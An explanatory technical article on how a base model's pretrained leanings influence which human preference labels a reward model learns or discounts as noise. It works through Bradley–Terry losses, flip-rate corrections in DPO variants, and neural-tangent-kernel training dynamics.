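# How pretraining shapes which human preferences a reward model treats as noise

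## Reward models, preference labels and priors

A reward model is a language model retrained to give any answer a single score, with higher scores for answers people prefer. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of chatbot training in which another language model learns to produce answers that score well. RLHF generates far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them in people's place.

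Developers usually start a reward model from a base model, a network that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. This network has leanings before it is trained on any human judgments. When a judgment goes against one of these leanings, the reward model may learn from it in full or give it little weight, or the developers may delete it before training because they take it for a mistake. The outcome depends partly on the leaning itself.

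In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models to name the greatest thing ever in one word. "Love" was the most likely start of the reply for all three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models that Google released in 2024. Users of the website EloEverything instead ranked "Universe" first. The site shows users two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. It computed the ranking from 1.8 million such choices by 12,515 users, using the Elo rating system from chess. The comparison is only an illustration, because the users are volunteers and not a representative sample of any population, they saw pictures beside the words, and they were asked a different question from the models.

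Suppose a developer shows the two answers to ten raters, and seven choose "The universe". How will those seven votes affect the reward model during training?

### From votes to scores

A language model's final layer assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, which has about 256,000 tokens for Gemma. To make a reward model, the developer usually replaces this layer with one that outputs a single number. The layers underneath, which turn a question and an answer into an internal representation, keep their pretrained values. The new layer typically starts from small random values, so the initial scores don't yet reflect any settled preference. The base model contributes the internal representation, in which some distinctions are already sharp and others hardly present.

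Each preference label consists of a question, two answers and a record of which answer a rater chose. Preference datasets are small compared with pretraining data. Skywork v0.2, a public collection on which developers have trained several leading open reward models, holds about 77,000 pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained on it in two passes, with batches of sixteen pairs, and adjusted only a small number of added weights.

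The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write Δ for the margin, the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The model assumes that a rater prefers the first answer with probability

σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of 4 gives 0.98. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 7 has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same question.

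Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(Δ) when the rater chose the first answer and −log σ(−Δ) when the rater chose the second. Suppose "Love" is the first answer and, early in training, the margin is 2 in its favour. A label for "Love" matches the current margin and has a loss of −log 0.881, or 0.127. A label for "The universe" is a contrary label, meaning one that goes against the current margin, and has a loss of −log 0.119, or 2.127. The two losses always differ by the margin.

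The slope of the loss matters more than its size because the slope determines how far each label moves the weights. At a margin of 2, the agreeing label pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − σ(2) = 0.119, while the contrary label pushes it down with a force of σ(2) = 0.881, more than seven times as much. At a margin of 5, the contrary label's force is 0.993, close to the maximum of 1, and the agreeing label's is 0.007. The plain Bradley–Terry loss therefore gives a contrary label more influence than an agreeing one, so any discounting has to come from elsewhere in the process.

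With seven votes against three, the pulls balance where 7σ(Δ) = 3(1 − σ(Δ)), which gives σ(Δ) = 0.3 and a margin of about −0.85. If nothing else held the margin in place, training would move it from 2 through zero to about −0.85, and the finished model would give "The universe" a 70% chance of winning, equal to the share of raters who chose it.

Real training seldom spends so long on one pair. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) observes that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or merge several judgments into a consensus. The seven-to-three split would therefore normally be missing from the training data, and the model would train on a single label for the pair, once or twice. The same weights also score every other pair, and training adjusts them to fit tens of thousands of other labels. A model may even have to score this pair without having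 trained on it. In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared ten finished reward models with the EloEverything ranking. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and the average rank of "Universe" was 320.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics has precise terms for updating an opinion with new evidence. Let θ be the unknown share of all people who would choose "The universe" over "Love". The prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, fixed before the votes come in. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed votes for each value of θ. For a particular sequence of seven votes for "The universe" and three for "Love", it is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, which is the updated distribution over θ.

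Suppose an analyst expects 20% of people to choose "The universe", and holds this expectation as firmly as if it came from ten earlier votes, two for and eight against. This prior is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8. Adding the seven new votes for and three against gives nine for and eleven against, which raises the analyst's estimate from 20% to 45%. The prior sample size is the number of labels that would carry as much weight as the prior, which here is ten. A second analyst has the same expectation but a prior sample size of 100. The table gives both analysts' estimates as votes accumulate, always with 70% in favour of "The universe".

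| New votes | Prior worth 10 votes | Prior worth 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 25% |
| 100 | 65% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 65% |

A strong prior slows how quickly the estimate changes, but enough votes overcome it. Every vote counts equally because the likelihood assumes that all votes were recorded correctly. If the likelihood instead includes a flip rate, which allows for votes recorded wrongly, the prior also affects whether a contrary vote counts as evidence.

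### How far pretrained weights are a prior

The Bayesian vocabulary applies in part to neural networks. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard correspondence, in which training minimizes the negative log posterior, the sum of a likelihood term and a prior term. For a reward model, the likelihood term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The prior term is often just weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a belief that the weights lie near zero. The formal prior in the training objective therefore contains nothing from pretraining.

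The pretrained weights determine where learning starts and make some things easier to learn than others. A distinction that the base model already represents clearly may need only a small change in the new scoring layer, whereas one that it barely represents needs changes deeper in the network. *PriFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models on example texts, uses the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the desired token as a proxy for how much adaptation that token requires. The value is 0.7 for a token with probability 0.5 and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001. The proxy was designed for producing text and doesn't measure how hard preference labels are to learn, but it shows one way to quantify ease of learning before training begins.

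The starting point affects reward models too. Christian and colleagues trained one reward model from Gemma and one from Meta's Llama, using the same data and settings. The gap between the models' value rankings was widest at the start and narrowed as they trained on more labels. Two analysts with different priors would also move closer together as they saw the same evidence.

Pretrained weights differ mathematically from a prior. A prior is a distribution whose spread determines how much evidence it takes to move its centre, whereas a set of pretrained weights is a single point. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives a Bayesian reading of initialization, but its prior is the random distribution from which an untrained network's weights are drawn, and a downloaded model comes with no such distribution. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that a starting point is a weak way to pass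 on knowledge, since good optimization should end in the same place wherever it began, unless several solutions fit the training data equally well. That exception matters a lot for reward models, because a network with billions of weights can fit 77,000 labels in many ways, and the starting point strongly affects which of these solutions training reaches.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues built a real prior from pretraining for image classifiers. They fitted a normal distribution around the pretrained weights, widened it by an adjustable factor, and added it to the training objective of the new task. The widening was necessary because being certain about the old task doesn't justify being certain about the new one. Making the distribution too narrow hurt accuracy much more than making it too wide. Standard reward-model training has no such factor, and a base model's prior sample size can't be read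 off directly, as it can for a beta distribution. In what follows, a reward model's prior means what the model favours, and how strongly, before it is trained on the preference labels in question. The prior's strength has to be measured by experiment.

### Three reasons for a contrary label

In the earlier example, where the margin is 2 in favour of "Love", the single label for "The universe" may have arisen in three different ways.

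A label may be a slip, meaning that it does not express the rater's own considered judgment. The rater may have clicked the wrong button, answered while tired, or chosen between two texts without finishing them. Factual errors that a rater would correct after looking the matter up are also slips, and they are not rare. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a later and larger preference collection, found that people who checked facts without a language model's help matched its verified labels less often than people who had that help, especially on objective tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to argue that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, because the task demands an answer. Labels produced this way may look deliberate, but they contain no information about what the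 rater values.

The second possibility is that the raters really differ. One may sincerely put the universe first and another love, without either making an error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a study of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Raters can also differ in how they interpret the question. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. They regard this as a fault in the question that better instructions could fix, and distinguish it from disagreement about values. Both raters have still reported what they think, so their labels are not noise in the sense that matters here.

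A reward model may also disagree with a label because the model is wrong about a judgment that nearly everyone shares. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for such errors using pairs of answers rewritten to differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon, length or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases, and the reward models among them did so more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon. A majority of three is weak evidence of a shared judgment on any one pair, but the evidence is stronger over hundreds of pairs. The study links these errors to the preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the models had learned to rely on such surface features more than people do. A reward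 model's errors about shared judgments can therefore come from its preference data rather than its base model.

Only a slip is label noise, though the field uses the term more loosely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, applies it both to annotators who make mistakes and to annotators who disagree. This looser usage can lead people to delete labels they should keep. Deleting slips makes the data a better record of what people think, but deleting sincere minority views makes it a worse one, and deleting a shared judgment that the model has wrong removes evidence that could have corrected the model. The line between slips and sincere preferences is somewhat blurry, since people make up some preferences on the spot and would choose differently on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a rater who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference, and consider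 it defensible to train on that preference.

The three cases produce the same line in the data, the same loss of 2.127 and the same pull on the margin. A label records which answer won but not which qualities decided it, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) stresses. Some datasets add a grade such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", and Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how to train on these grades in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, but a grade measures how strong a preference was, not where it came from. Telling the cases apart requires more labels. Asking the same rater again would expose many slips, and asking other raters would distinguish a divided public from a united one. If a dataset has only one label per pair, the training procedure has nothing else to use except the model's own margin. A procedure that uses the margin to decide which labels are slips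 is using the prior to assess evidence against that same prior.

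## How a contrary label is explained away

Suppose again that a reward model favours "Love" over "The universe" by a margin Δ, and that a single label records a win for "The universe". Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers "Love" with probability σ(Δ) and "The universe" with probability σ(−Δ). Suppose also that any recorded label has a probability ε, the flip rate, of being the reverse of the rater's judgment. A win for "The universe" can then enter the record in two ways. Either the rater preferred "The universe" and the record is correct, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(−Δ), or the rater preferred "Love" and the record is wrong, which has probability εσ(Δ). Bayes' rule gives the probability that this contrary label is a flip:

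P(flip) = εσ(Δ) / [εσ(Δ) + (1 − ε)σ(−Δ)].

Since σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) equals e^Δ, the odds take a simpler form:

P(flip) / P(no flip) = [ε/(1 − ε)] × e^Δ.

The first factor is an assumption about raters in general. The second depends only on the model, and each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds of a flip by 2.7. With ε = 0.1, the contrary label has a 10% probability of being a flip at a margin of 0, 45% at a margin of 2 and 86% at a margin of 4. A confident model therefore treats as probable noise the same label, from the same rater, that an undecided model would treat as probably genuine. An agreeing label at a margin of 4 has only a 0.2% probability of being a flip, though its rater may have been no more careful.

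The formula accounts for slips, through ε, and sincere differences between raters, through σ(−Δ). It takes Δ as known, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. If an analyst gives the margin of 4 an 80% chance of being right and allows a 20% chance that the true margin is −4, the probability that the contrary label is a flip falls from 86% to 29%.

### The choice of flip rate

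A contrary label is more likely than not to be a flip once the model's confidence in its favoured answer exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is the flip rate. That threshold falls from 90% confidence (a margin of 2.2) at ε = 0.1 to 70% (a margin of 0.85) at ε = 0.3, so an inflated flip rate makes a contrary label much easier to dismiss.

Papers on noisy preferences often say that 20–40% of labels are noisy. The figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected error rates from earlier work, including 19–37% for crowd workers on one set of questions. The paper counts a label as noisy if it disagrees with a reference judgment, such as a domain expert's, so the figure includes sincere disagreement and is not an estimate of ε.

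In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) compared materials scientists' choices about crystals with a hand-written numerical score. The experts' votes disagreed with the score 21% of the time, but a model that allowed for reversed labels gave a flip rate of about 5%. Ten of the experts also judged the same 200 comparisons. If they had followed the score and made only independent errors, two experts who each departed from it 20% of the time would have disagreed with each other 32% of the time. Observed disagreement was below the rate expected from independent errors for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, which suggests that they shared a criterion missing from the score. That count isn't conclusive, since some comparisons are harder than others, and the paper relies on a further analysis that accounts for difficulty. An analyst who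 treated all 21% as flips would lower the margin needed to dismiss a label from 2.9 to 1.3. A pretrained leaning differs from a hand-written score, but an analyst could make the same mistake with it.

Estimating ε from the labels also requires an assumption, usually that ε is below one half. Replacing ε with 1 − ε and reversing every margin leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from the data alone whether the labels are mostly accurate or mostly reversed.

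### The pull of a contrary label

Under the plain Bradley–Terry loss, a contrary label has a pull of σ(Δ) on the margin. A loss that allows for flips uses the total probability of the recorded label, counting both ways in which it could have arisen. For a contrary label this loss is −log[(1 − ε)σ(−Δ) + εσ(Δ)]. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, derive its slope, which for a contrary label gives a pull of

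(1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−Δ)].

This expression equals P(no flip) × σ(Δ) − P(flip) × σ(−Δ), which is the pull of the label if it is correct minus the pull of the opposite label, each weighted by its probability. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| Margin against the label | Probability of a flip | Pull under the plain loss | Pull when the loss allows for flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
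| 2 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

The pull in the last column peaks at 0.5, near a margin of 1.1, and then fades towards zero. At a margin of 8, a contrary label adds about 8 to the plain loss, but the loss that allows for flips levels off and can never exceed −log 0.1, or 2.3, per label. Leaving such a label unfitted therefore adds little to the loss, and a small pull from other labels or from a penalty on changing the weights is enough to outweigh the label's own.

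If a pair has many labels, the loss can still recover the majority view. At a margin of 4, an agreeing label pulls the other way with a force of 0.016, so one contrary label outweighs seven agreeing ones. For the vote of seven to three in favour of "The universe", the margin settles at −1.10, compared with −0.85 under the plain loss, because the new loss treats some of the three votes for "Love" as flips.

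If the recorded minority is smaller than the assumed flip rate, the fitted model treats the raters as unanimous. Suppose that 8% of raters sincerely prefer "The universe" and nobody makes a slip, but ε is set to 0.1 in the loss. At that rate, flips alone would make 10% of the labels contrary, more than the 8% recorded. No finite margin then minimizes the loss, so training keeps raising the margin for "Love".

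### How many labels overturn a prior

The pull describes a single step of training. To count the labels that a firm leaning can withstand, suppose that the prior on Δ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and that n raters all choose "The universe". Under the plain loss, the most probable margin after n contrary labels satisfies

Δ = μ − nτ²σ(Δ).

Since σ(Δ) is below 1, one label can move the most probable margin by at most τ². With μ = 4 and τ = 1, a single contrary label lowers that margin from 4 to 3.05. With τ = 0.5, the margin falls only to 3.76.

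Bringing the margin Δ down to zero, where σ(Δ) is one half, takes n = 2μ/τ² labels if all of them are contrary. With μ = 4, that is 8 labels for τ = 1 and 32 for τ = 0.5. If only a share s of the labels is contrary, the total rises to 2μ/[τ²(2s − 1)], which is 20 labels for the seven-to-three split with μ = 4 and τ = 1.

Allowing for flips at ε = 0.1 changes these numbers only slightly when the prior is moderate. It takes 10 unanimous labels instead of 8 for μ = 4 and τ = 1, because several independent flips in a row are very unlikely. A firmer leaning behaves differently. For μ = 8 and τ = 1, the plain loss needs 16 labels and the margin declines steadily as they arrive. With the loss that allows for flips, the most probable margin stays just below 8 through the nineteenth label and drops to zero at the twentieth. Training would miss that drop. It adjusts the margin in small steps down the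 slope of the loss, and from a starting point of 8 it would remain close to 8 until about 140 unanimous labels had accumulated. (A heavy-tailed prior gives way more easily than a normal one.)

These counts are for labels that all concern the same pair. Each pair usually has only one label, so the evidence against a leaning has to come from other pairs that the network represents similarly. The base model's representation determines which pairs those are.

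### Losses with a fixed flip rate

Researchers have mostly developed and tested such losses on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the chatbot's current probability of giving the answer divided by a reference model's probability of giving it. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the chatbot from before preference training, so every margin starts at zero and every label starts with the same probability of being a flip. In a reward model with a new scoring layer, margins also start close to zero. The base model's leanings then affect the margins through training. If training first fits the labels that match those leanings, the resulting margins make the labels that don't match seem more likely to be flips.

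The oldest remedy is label smoothing, known as cDPO when applied to DPO. It trains on each label with weight 1 − ε and on the opposite label with weight ε, which lowers every label's pull by ε. At a margin of 4 and ε = 0.1, a contrary label still has a pull of 0.88. An agreeing label pushes the margin back down once it exceeds 2.2, so smoothing mainly limits how confident the model can become. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a variant for graded labels, where the weight on the recorded choice falls from 0.95 for the strongest grade to 0.65 for the weakest. Agreeing labels of the weakest grade would then stop raising the margin at about 0.6.

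*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a different correction, rDPO, which assumes the flip rate ε is known. Its loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on correct labels. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the pull of every label, which makes the contrary label's pull 1.11 at a margin of 4. Neither correction uses the margin to estimate whether a particular label was flipped.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, regard it as a defect if a flipped label still influences training when the model is confident that the label is wrong. They call a loss "redescending" if this influence falls to zero as the model's confidence grows, and they prove that DPO, label smoothing, rDPO and two other variants lack the property. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, has it because it multiplies a label's influence by a power of the probability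 that the model gives the label. The proof assumes that the model has already learned the true preferences from clean data and gives flipped labels a very low probability. Ignoring those labels is clearly right under these assumptions. But if the model's confidence comes from pretraining and is mistaken, the same property suppresses the correct labels that could have changed the model.

These losses have had mixed results in tests with artificially flipped labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, rDPO outperformed both DPO and label smoothing. Xu and colleagues later reversed 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, selecting them by features of each pair. After training on these labels, rDPO favoured the better answer in 47.7% of test pairs, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to length, so that shorter answers tended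 to win. When 20% or more of the labels were reversed, Dr. DPO, another loss designed to withstand flips, did worse than plain DPO. Labels flipped by length look the same in the data as a sincere preference for brevity, and a loss designed for random errors cannot distinguish the two.

### Estimating the flip rate during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes the flip posterior for every label during training. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting a model with hidden variables by alternating between two steps. Here the hidden variable is whether a label is correct. The first step uses the current margin and the rater's estimated reliability to calculate w, the probability that the label is correct (one minus the P(flip) above). The second step trains the model on the recorded label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w, then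 sets the rater's reliability to the average w of that rater's labels. The version for small batches moves the reliability only part of the way towards each new average. At a margin of 4 and a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.14 and the contrary label's pull is 0.12, the same as in the table.

In one of the paper's examples, the task was to sort a text about a Korean film into one of fourteen numbered categories and reply with only the number. Both answers gave the right number, but the preferred one also invented and classified more texts, some of them wrongly, while the rejected one added only a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037. If the reliability was still near its starting value of 0.9, that corresponds to a margin of about 5.5 against the label. The low weight looks right, and a reader can confirm this from the instructions. The same margin would produce the same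 weight for a label about values, where there are no instructions to check it against.

A rater who often disagrees with the model receives a lower reliability estimate, which reduces the pull of that rater's labels even when the model scores both responses equally. At that margin of zero, a label from a rater with reliability 0.6 has a quarter of the pull of one from a rater with reliability 0.9. Cao and colleagues trained on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human raters, and found a group of raters with low reliability at every starting value they used between 0.80 and 0.99. They describe these raters as noisy, but pure error explains only a minority of disagreements in such data, so some of these raters may hold minority views.

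Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust incorrect labels. When they flipped labels at random, the estimates closely followed the true reliability as the noise increased, but true reliability was measured as agreement with labels from GPT-4o, another language model. The test shows that the method can estimate how many labels are random errors, but not what happens when many raters sincerely disagree with the model, because by design it includes no such raters.

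The gains in answer quality depend on the settings. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, RE-PO raised a Mistral model's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9, but only to about 31% with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. Training on MultiPref brought smaller gains, from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

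Raters probably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers than on short ones. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, therefore estimates a separate ε for each pair of answers. A logistic regression predicts ε from the answers' lengths, the probabilities the chatbot gives them, and their scores, including the absolute margin. The method alternates between training this regression and training the chatbot.

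The margin can thus count twice, once in the posterior and once in the flip rate. If the regression learns that large margins go with flips, the model's confidence raises ε for the same pairs on which it already counts against a contrary label. Once ε exceeds 0.5, training moves the model towards the answer that the rater rejected. The guarantee that the regression finds the correct flip rates again assumes that the chatbot's preference probabilities are accurate.

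In tests with artificial flips, FA-DPO did much better than the fixed-rate losses. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, a small Pythia model trained with FA-DPO favoured the better answer in 70.8% of test pairs, compared with 53.9% for label smoothing. On HH_Golden, where the preferred answers are much better than the rejected ones, the figures were 98.8% and 60.9%. The test suited FA-DPO in one respect, because a logistic model using the same kinds of features also produced the flips. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving their regression only the length features in these runs, so the results support estimating ε from length but provide little evidence about estimating it from the margin. They used the full set of features only on data without added flips, where accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 68.2% with plain DPO to 73.1% with FA-DPO.

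Flips may also be more common in one direction than the other, for example when tired raters click the longer answer. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows each pair a separate flip rate for each direction and derives ideal weights for the labels. These weights depend on how strongly people truly prefer one answer, which is usually unknown.

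### Training on the reversed label

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, that neither answer is clearly better. The method divides each label's influence among three losses. One reinforces the recorded choice, one reinforces the opposite choice, and one shrinks the margin towards zero. The shares depend on how many standard deviations the pair's margin is above or below a running average over recent labels.

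Under this scheme, a label can be treated as suspect even when the model agrees with it. If labels have lately had an average margin of 2 in their favour, with a standard deviation of 1, a label with a margin of 1 in its favour is one standard deviation below average. With the settings of the main experiments, that shortfall multiplies the odds of "flip" against "correct" by 38. Cho and colleagues say that the shares aren't calibrated probabilities and only determine how to train on each pair. To limit early mistakes, the method uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training and holds back its corrections when no possibility clearly dominates.

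Even without artificially flipped labels, PLC-DPO's answers beat plain DPO's 60.5% of the time on average across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, while RE-PO's won 49.2%. On two of the datasets, PLC-DPO only matched plain DPO with the original labels, but it won about 70% of comparisons after Cho and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random. The judge was usually a reward model, so it may share the preferences that determined which labels PLC-DPO reversed. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO also beat plain DPO, winning 56.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.25% on the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark.

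Cho and colleagues also tested whether the method had identified the right labels. With 20% of labels reversed at random, a reversed label received a larger "flip" share than an unaltered one in 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Extending the initial period of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training barely changed this figure. In a second test, which they call hard-pair corruption, the figure was 29% with 5% of labels reversed, 49% with 20% and 59% with 30%. At the 5% rate, the average "flip" share was 0.275 for the original labels and 0.074 for the reversed ones. A model that already favoured the reversed answers would produce this pattern. Cho and colleagues caution that some of the original labels may have been wrong.

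On MultiPref, the share for "neither is clearly better" was only slightly higher when raters were split, averaging 0.090 compared with 0.081 when they were unanimous. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the chatbot and its reference model share systematic errors, as they can when both are built from the same base model.

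## How fine-tuning keeps a model near its starting point

A leaning from pretraining can survive preference training even if the developer uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss, deletes no labels and makes no allowance for flipped ones. Labels that contradict the leaning then count in full, but training is short, and in that time it changes some of a network's judgments far more than others. Developers may also deliberately keep a model near its starting point by penalizing changes to its weights or departures from a reference model.

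### Fast and slow directions

The same weights score every pair of answers, so a label on one pair also moves the margins of other pairs. The neural tangent kernel measures how far. For each pair, list how much the margin would change for a slight increase in each weight. This list is the gradient of the margin. For two pairs i and j, the kernel K(i, j) is the sum of the products of matching entries in their gradients. One small training step on a label for pair j then moves the margin of pair i by

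step size × pull of the label × K(i, j).

A label for "The universe" over "Love" might noticeably move the margin between "Mathematics" and "Kindness" and hardly touch a pair about tax forms.

The formula describes a whole training run only if two conditions hold, which *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) calls linearization and fixed features. Linearization requires the outputs to change almost in proportion to changes in the weights, and fixed features requires the gradients to stay close to their values before training. If both hold, the kernel is fixed before the model trains on any labels, and the course of training follows from it.

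Let r be the list of errors on the training pairs, where an error is the margin that would fit the labels minus the current margin. With a squared-error loss and small steps, r changes at the rate −Kr. Some patterns of error keep their shape under this rule and only shrink. These patterns are the eigenvectors of K, called directions here, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. After a training time t (the step size times the number of steps), the error along a direction is

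r(t) = r(0) × e^(−λt).

If training stops at t = 5, a direction with λ = 1 has e^(−5), or 0.7%, of its error left, while a direction with λ = 0.01 has e^(−0.05), or 95%, left. A preference that depends on the slower direction is therefore still almost entirely unlearned. Doubling the training time would reduce the remaining error in that direction only to 90%. Reducing it to 1% would take until t = 460, which is 92 times the original training time.

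A direction can be slow because few pairs contribute to it or because their gradients are short. If n pairs have nearly the same gradient, of length g, they form a direction with an eigenvalue of about ng². Other things being equal, a preference that shows up in 10 pairs is therefore learned a hundred times more slowly than one that shows up in 1,000. A preference that shows up in 1,000 pairs is slowed by the same factor if its gradients are a tenth as long because the base model barely represents the distinction raters are making. More labels can make up for a weak representation, but gradients a tenth as long require a hundred times as many labels.

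A reward model's margins start near zero, so a pair that depends on a slow direction has no old score to preserve and gets whatever score the fast directions imply. If the model quickly learns that warm, positive answers tend to win, it will score "Love" above "The universe", and training may stop before the labels that would correct this pair take effect. Two base models with different fast directions would then produce different reward models from the same labels, which would fit the gap in values that Christian and colleagues measured between Gemma and Llama.

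The exact exponential decay holds for the squared-error loss. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, an error that is already small shrinks at a rate of roughly λσ(Δ)σ(−Δ), which is at most a quarter of λ. Errors therefore shrink more slowly in every direction, and the slow directions are even further from converging when training ends.

### How well the kernel account fits reward models

If the developer freezes the base model and trains only the new scoring layer, the margin is exactly linear in the weights being trained. The gradient of a pair's margin is then the difference between the base model's representations of the two answers, which stays the same throughout training. If the base model represents two answers almost identically, this gradient is close to zero, and even a large amount of labelling will hardly separate them.

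When all the layers train, the account is an approximation. Malladi and colleagues tested it on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, using 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 of the tasks, a classifier built from the kernel alone came close to ordinary fine-tuning, and on eight of those the training itself consistently showed kernel behavior. With 16 examples per class, the kernel classifier was 88.3% accurate on the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning, but only 56.0% accurate on sorting questions by type, compared with 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds for these counts by hand, and some were lenient. For example, they counted linearization as holding if the linearized model achieved half the improvement that fine-tuning did.

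The good results depended on phrasing each task as a blank to fill in, so that the model could use its existing output layer. For sentiment, the blank might follow "It was", with "great" and "terrible" as the possible answers. With a new classification layer, the kernel fell as much as 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been about 3. Malladi and colleagues' proof that fine-tuning can show kernel behavior also assumes that a wide enough pretrained network would already solve the task. They point out that a randomly initialized output layer violates this assumption, and reward models usually have such a layer. The kernel account is therefore a better guide to which preferences a reward model will learn early than to where a long training run would end.

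The optimizer also affects how far each label moves the weights. Most developers use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. According to Malladi and colleagues, Adam's steps early in training depend on the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. In a batch of one label, a contrary label with a pull of 0.88 would then move the weights no further than an agreeing label with a pull of 0.12. In larger batches, labels with larger pulls still contribute more to the summed gradient, so the contrary label keeps part of its advantage.

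Many developers train reward models with LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. This restriction may not hold a model closer to its starting point than ordinary fine-tuning does. Malladi and colleagues prove that if ordinary gradient descent shows kernel behavior, LoRA has nearly the same kernel as long as the thin matrices are wide enough, so LoRA doesn't change which directions the model learns quickly and which it learns slowly. The result doesn't cover preferences that require the network to develop new features. For those preferences, a narrow correction may be an obstacle because it limits how each layer can change.

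The number of passes through the data determines t. Developers usually make one or two, because further passes tend to overfit. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models with DPO for five passes, and most runs had their lowest loss on held-out data at the end of the first. That loss is an average over all held-out pairs, so a preference that appears in 1% of them has almost no effect on it. A developer who stops at the lowest loss will therefore usually stop before the model has learned a rare preference that it learns slowly.

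### Early stopping and noisy labels

One justification for stopping training early is that it protects a network from wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves this for a simple setting. The inputs fall into tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. At most a share ρ of the given labels in each cluster are wrong. The true labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes are at least δ apart. The network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer with random initial weights, and it trains by gradient descent on squared error.

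If ρ is at most δ/8, the network will, with high probability, assign the true label to every training input after a small number of steps, including the inputs whose labels were wrong. For two classes labelled −1 and 1, the gap δ is 2, so the guarantee holds when up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster are wrong.

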